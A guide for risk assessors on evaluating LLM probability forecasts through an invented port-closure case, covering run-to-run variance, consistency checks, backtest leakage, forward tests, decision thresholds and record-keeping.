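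Repeated runs of the same wording often give similar estimates. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked an LLM for three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between repeated runs. The remaining 4% can still matter. If the forecasts had an overall standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard deviation between repeated runs would be about 2 points, enough to move the port estimate from 3% to 5%.

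Forecasts from systems that search the web can vary for more reasons. *AIA Forecaster* reports that single runs were unstable because a run could miss a key fact or use a wrong base rate. A simple average of many runs was hard to beat. An LLM asked to read the forecasts and choose a final number gave outliers too much weight and did worse than the average.

The record should include every answer the model gave, with the average and spread for each wording of the question. A narrow spread is only weak evidence of accuracy, because repeated runs of one model share most of their errors.

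### Test whether the answers fit together

If a set of probabilities is inconsistent, at least one of them must be wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested LLMs against ten consistency rules. The table applies several similar rules to invented answers about the port.

| Check | Rule | AI system's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Long closure 12%, no long closure 95% | Fails: the total is 107% |
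| Longer closure | More than 30 days can't be likelier than more than 7 | 3% and 12% | Passes |
| Joint event | Two events together can't be likelier than either one | Severe hurricane 5%, long closure 12%, both 6% | Fails: 6% is more than 5% |
| Condition | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | Hurricane 5%, closure if hurricane 40%, both 6% | Fails: the product is 2% |
| Longer period | Five years can't be safer than the first year alone | One year 12%, five years 15% | Passes, but needs a reason |

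Small gaps are normal, so the researchers measured each failure by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its complement, the measure is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

A score of 0.01 or more counted as a failure, which is about what a forecast produces if it gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. The port's 12% and 95% score worse, at 0.016, even though they exceed 100% by 7 points rather than 10. The measure penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, which suits risk assessment.

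OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the complement check on more than half of the question pairs and gave clearly different answers to more than half of the paraphrased questions.

For the last row of the table, if the annual risk is a steady 12% and the years are independent, the chance of at least one long closure in five years is 1 − 0.88⁵, or 47%. A five-year estimate of 15% breaks no rule of probability, but it implies that a port with no long closure in the first year has only about a 3.4% chance of one in the next four years combined, so the annual risk would have to fall from 12% to below 1%.

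A risk of 12% a year could be consistent with 15% over five years if the risk is expected to fall, for example because a new breakwater opens in 2028. Uncertainty about the rate explains less of the gap. If the true rate is equally likely to be 2% or 22%, the average is 12% a year, but the five-year risk is still 40%. If the system gives no reason for a falling risk, the assessor has two conflicting estimates, because 15% over five years corresponds to a steady 3.2% a year.

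Consistency varies widely among newer models. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records and asked for a probability both directly and in parts, then combined the parts. The two results differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, comparable to answering 12% directly and getting 8.6% from the combined parts.

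Every question had a known correct probability, so Potash could also compare consistency with accuracy. Depending on the model, direct answers with a large gap had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those with hardly any gap. Some of this difference is inevitable, since two different answers can't both be right. The test left out target probabilities below 10%, where many risk estimates fall.

An assessor can't assume that an answer calculated from its parts is better than a direct one. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's two answers were far apart, the calculated one was usually closer to the truth, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. A failed check is worth repeating with answers averaged over several wordings, which removes some inconsistencies but not others.

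Each question should be asked in a separate conversation. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models across the possible outcomes of a single event, perhaps because a model that estimates the outcomes together can make its probabilities consistent.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. A system that gives a 12% chance of a closure in a year, 88% for no closure and 47% for a closure within five years passes these checks even if the true annual rate is 2%. A forecaster who always answers 50% also passes several of them. In the 2024 study, consistency on conditional probabilities correlated with accuracy across models at 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for the complement check. The conditional check is therefore more informative, though better models may simply do well on both consistency and accuracy.

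Adjusting inconsistent probabilities until they add up does little to make them more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested several ways of correcting forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, less than the 6.6% from averaging ten runs. An LLM not trained for the task also made the forecasts consistent, but it worsened the score by 4%.

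The researchers trained a model to read the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts, and it improved the score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% when they withheld the reasoning. An assessor who finds a conflict should likewise look for the mistaken assumption behind it.

### Backtests and leakage

In a backtest, a system forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet. The port authority could ask the system which of 20 ports would have a long closure in 2023, restrict it to information from before that year, and score the answers the same afternoon. The main problem with backtests is leakage of later information, which can come through the model's memory, web searches or the choice of questions.

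*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a US Federal Reserve statement from 2021. If its training data include news from 2022, it can recall that inflation rose without inferring anything from the statement. Telling a model to ignore such information does not reliably prevent this, according to *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026).

Testing a model only on events after its stated training cutoff is safer, but Paleka and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper on pitfalls in evaluating forecasters that these dates are approximate. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, but when a prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided that nobody later adds news to its standing instructions.

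Search tools return later information even when someone sets a date limit. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions. The filtered results included a page with major later information for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. A page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. One page was a missile database from 2017 that its publisher had kept updating until 2023. Another was an old article with new headlines beside it.

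Pages that leaked major information made an ordinary forecaster look excellent. Its Brier score was 0.108 with those pages and 0.242 with clean pages, which helped no more than having no pages at all. The researchers compared them on 93 questions for which the search had found the answer, so leakage would improve the average score on a typical backtest by less.

Stricter filtering reduces leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a date filter, an LLM that screens each page, date limits on other data tools, and a block on websites that report the outcomes. *OracleProto* (2026) found leaks in only 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. But if a system reads 50 such results per question and the leaks are independent, about half of the questions will have at least one leak.

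The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" Anyone who knows that a tester is scoring it in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, if a port authority writes its questions from news reports, they will tend to be about ports that closed, because the news mostly covers those.

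Even partial leakage can greatly improve a score. Suppose that, without leaked information, a system would give a 20% chance to a closure that did happen, for a squared error of 0.64. If a partly remembered headline moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 60%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.16. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this relationship in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

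Zhang and Stadie also show that a common test for leakage doesn't work. Auditors often compare a model's scores before and after its training cutoff and treat better scores on earlier events as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only events after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorized any of the answers. Four still did better on the earlier events, because models legitimately know more about the period close to their training.

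Better tests for leakage are to look for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the training cutoff, or to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events. Using such methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had looked suspicious.

Removing suspect questions is another common remedy, but it changes what the test measures. When Spiro did this, GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242. Some of that decline would have happened even without leakage, because the models had answered all of the removed questions correctly. The human crowd's score also worsened, from 0.084 to 0.100.

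A backtest is therefore more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. If a system does badly even when some of the answers may have leaked to it, it is unlikely to do well without them. A developer who presents a good backtest should state which leakage routes remain, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends.

### Run a forward test instead

A forward test uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The port authority could run one as follows:

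1. **Write the questions.** For each of 20 ports, ask every month whether it will close for more than 24 hours.
2. **Set the rules.** Choose the score, the closing date and the source that will settle each answer.
3. **Choose a comparison.** Record what each port's base rate and an engineer would predict.
4. **Freeze the forecasts.** Save them with the date, model version, prompts and inputs before any outcome is known.
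5. **Score everything.** Include the forecasts that look foolish afterwards.

The fourth step follows a recommendation in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), whose own test was retrospective. An authority that rents a commercial model can't freeze the model itself, so it should repeat part of the test when the provider changes the version.

The number of questions needed depends on how much the results vary. If the system's squared error is on average 0.03 lower than the base rate's, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, a 95% interval will exclude zero after about (1.96 × 0.15/0.03)² = 96 questions. An 80% chance of detecting the improvement requires about twice as many. Twenty ports supply 240 questions in a year, but one hurricane can close several ports at once, so these questions provide less information than 240 independent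 ones would.

Testing on a single season can also favor an extreme forecast that happens to be right. If the authority tests ten systems and one forecasts no hurricanes, that system may score best in a calm year. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with forecasters who bet everything on one election result. Testing across several seasons makes such luck less likely to decide the ranking.

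Success on one type of question may not carry over to another. *WorldCup Arena* (2026) collected LLM forecasts before each match of a football World Cup, and the models did 20 to 44 points better on questions about the whole tournament than on single matches. A system that predicts 24-hour port closures well may still misjudge closures longer than seven days, which are too rare to test directly.

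### Would a different answer change the decision?

A protective measure pays on expected loss when the annual probability is above

annual cost / (damage per event × share of events prevented)

With the same weights on the base rate, the expert panel and the AI systems, the port's pooled estimate is 3.6% when averaged in log odds and 4.6% when averaged linearly. The table compares those figures with three measures that would each prevent nearly every long closure. A long closure costs $50 million. The first two measures are invented for illustration.

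| Measure | Annual cost | Pays above | At 3.6% | At 4.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby repair contract | $0.5 million | 1% | Buy | Buy |
| Reserve dredger and power supply | $2 million | 4% | Don't buy | Buy |
| Second channel | $3 million | 6% | Don't build | Don't build |

The dispute affects only the decision whether to buy the reserve dredger and power supply. If the true rate had to be either 3.6% or 4.6%, the wrong choice would cost only $200,000 or $300,000 a year. But the true rate could lie well outside that range. Suppose it has an 80% chance of being 2% and a 20% chance of being 12%. The average is 4%, exactly the threshold, so buying and not buying have the same expected cost.

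Learning the true rate would then be worth $800,000 a year. If the authority was planning to buy, it would have an 80% chance of finding that the rate was only 2% and saving $1 million a year by not buying. No survey will reveal the rate exactly, but a $100,000 study of the silt could pay for itself by removing a small part of the uncertainty.

The damage figure should be checked just as carefully. If a long closure costs $60 million instead of $50 million, the threshold falls from 4% to 3.3%, and buying is the better choice under either estimate.

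### What to record, and who answers for the number

A later reader should be able to see where the number came from and who changed it. This is an invented record for the port:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | The full wording, including event, dates, condition and unit |
| System | Model name and version, search on, high reasoning effort |
| Date and prompts | 5 October 2026; four wordings saved in full |
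| Answers | All 20, with the average and range for each wording |
| Sources | Saved copies, with the passages that supplied each figure |
| Human changes | Analyst rejected a survey of one-day closures; estimate fell from 12% to 3.5% |
| Use | Choice of protective measures for 2027 |
| Responsible person | The named manager who approved the estimate |

Saved copies matter because web pages change and providers withdraw models. Saving the rejected answers also matters, since otherwise an analyst could run a prompt twenty times and keep only the number that suits the project.

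Structured expert elicitation already includes much of this, such as written reasons and separate first and second estimates. The UK government's *AQuA Book* (2025) has similar requirements for analysis that informs government decisions. Its *Definitions and concepts* chapter says that good analysis is evidenced, documented and proportionate to its effect.

The chapter names four roles: commissioner, analyst, assurer and approver. At the port, the director could commission the estimate, an analyst could produce it, an engineer from another team could check it, and the head of risk could approve it. An LLM can help with the work, but it can't take responsibility for any of these roles.

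Staff guidance from the Australian Department of Finance requires disclosure when AI-generated content significantly influences a decision, but not for routine drafting or summarising that a colleague has reviewed and approved. Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* dates the guidance to March and April 2026.

An assessor should disclose an AI estimate of 12% that could justify a new channel. Exempting AI summaries from disclosure is risky because an analyst may take a wrong rate from one without ever asking the system for a probability. This could happen if, for example, the summary leaves out that a survey counted one-day closures. An assessor should therefore also disclose any AI summary that supplied a figure or determined which evidence people read.

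Contracts increasingly cover AI. The department's work-order templates require contractors permitted to use AI to choose only approved systems, check the outputs and keep detailed records. Australia's model clauses require a seller to get written approval before using an AI system, according to Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses*. The law firm warns agencies against copying the clauses without thinking about how they will work, and the Digital Transformation Agency, which publishes them, tells buyers to tailor them to the risks.

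Canada's tender terms now require bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", iAfrica reports. The change followed a health report with fabricated citations, which the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte had already refunded part of its fee for an Australian government report with similar errors.

If a contractor discloses only that it used AI, the buyer can't tell which numbers came from it. A port authority that commissions a risk assessment should ask the contractor to mark every probability that an AI system produced or changed, and to supply the record behind each one.

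Disclosing AI use also doesn't transfer responsibility to the software. Under an Australian government plan, consultants remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they use generative AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. After South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy, the minister promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. At the port, the contractor is responsible for the estimate it delivers, and the manager is responsible for approving its use.

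### How much checking is enough?

A rough early calculation of the probability at which the decision would change can save most of the checking. For the port, the base rate is 2%, the expert estimate is 5% and the AI estimate is 12%, all above the 1% at which the standby repair contract is worth its cost. Once the assessor has confirmed that the figures refer to the same event and unit, further work on the AI estimate is unlikely to change the decision about the contract.

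If an estimate only helps to choose topics for a meeting, a clear question and a few repeated runs are enough. The decision about the reserve dredger and power supply justifies the full set of consistency checks, a look at the main sources and perhaps the silt study. An authority that expects to use the same system for years should also start a forward test now, even though the results will come too late for this decision.

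The amount of checking should depend on how people will use the estimate, not on how casually someone asked for it. *Frequently Asked Questions*, Best Practice and Impact's guidance for UK government analysts, notes that one-off analyses often become evidence for important policy decisions. If a manager copies a probability from a quick chatbot conversation into an investment proposal, it needs the same checks as any other figure in the proposal.

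For the $5 billion fuel terminal, the authority would learn more by paying engineers to inspect the tanks and test the safety systems than by paying for an expensive review of the AI estimate.
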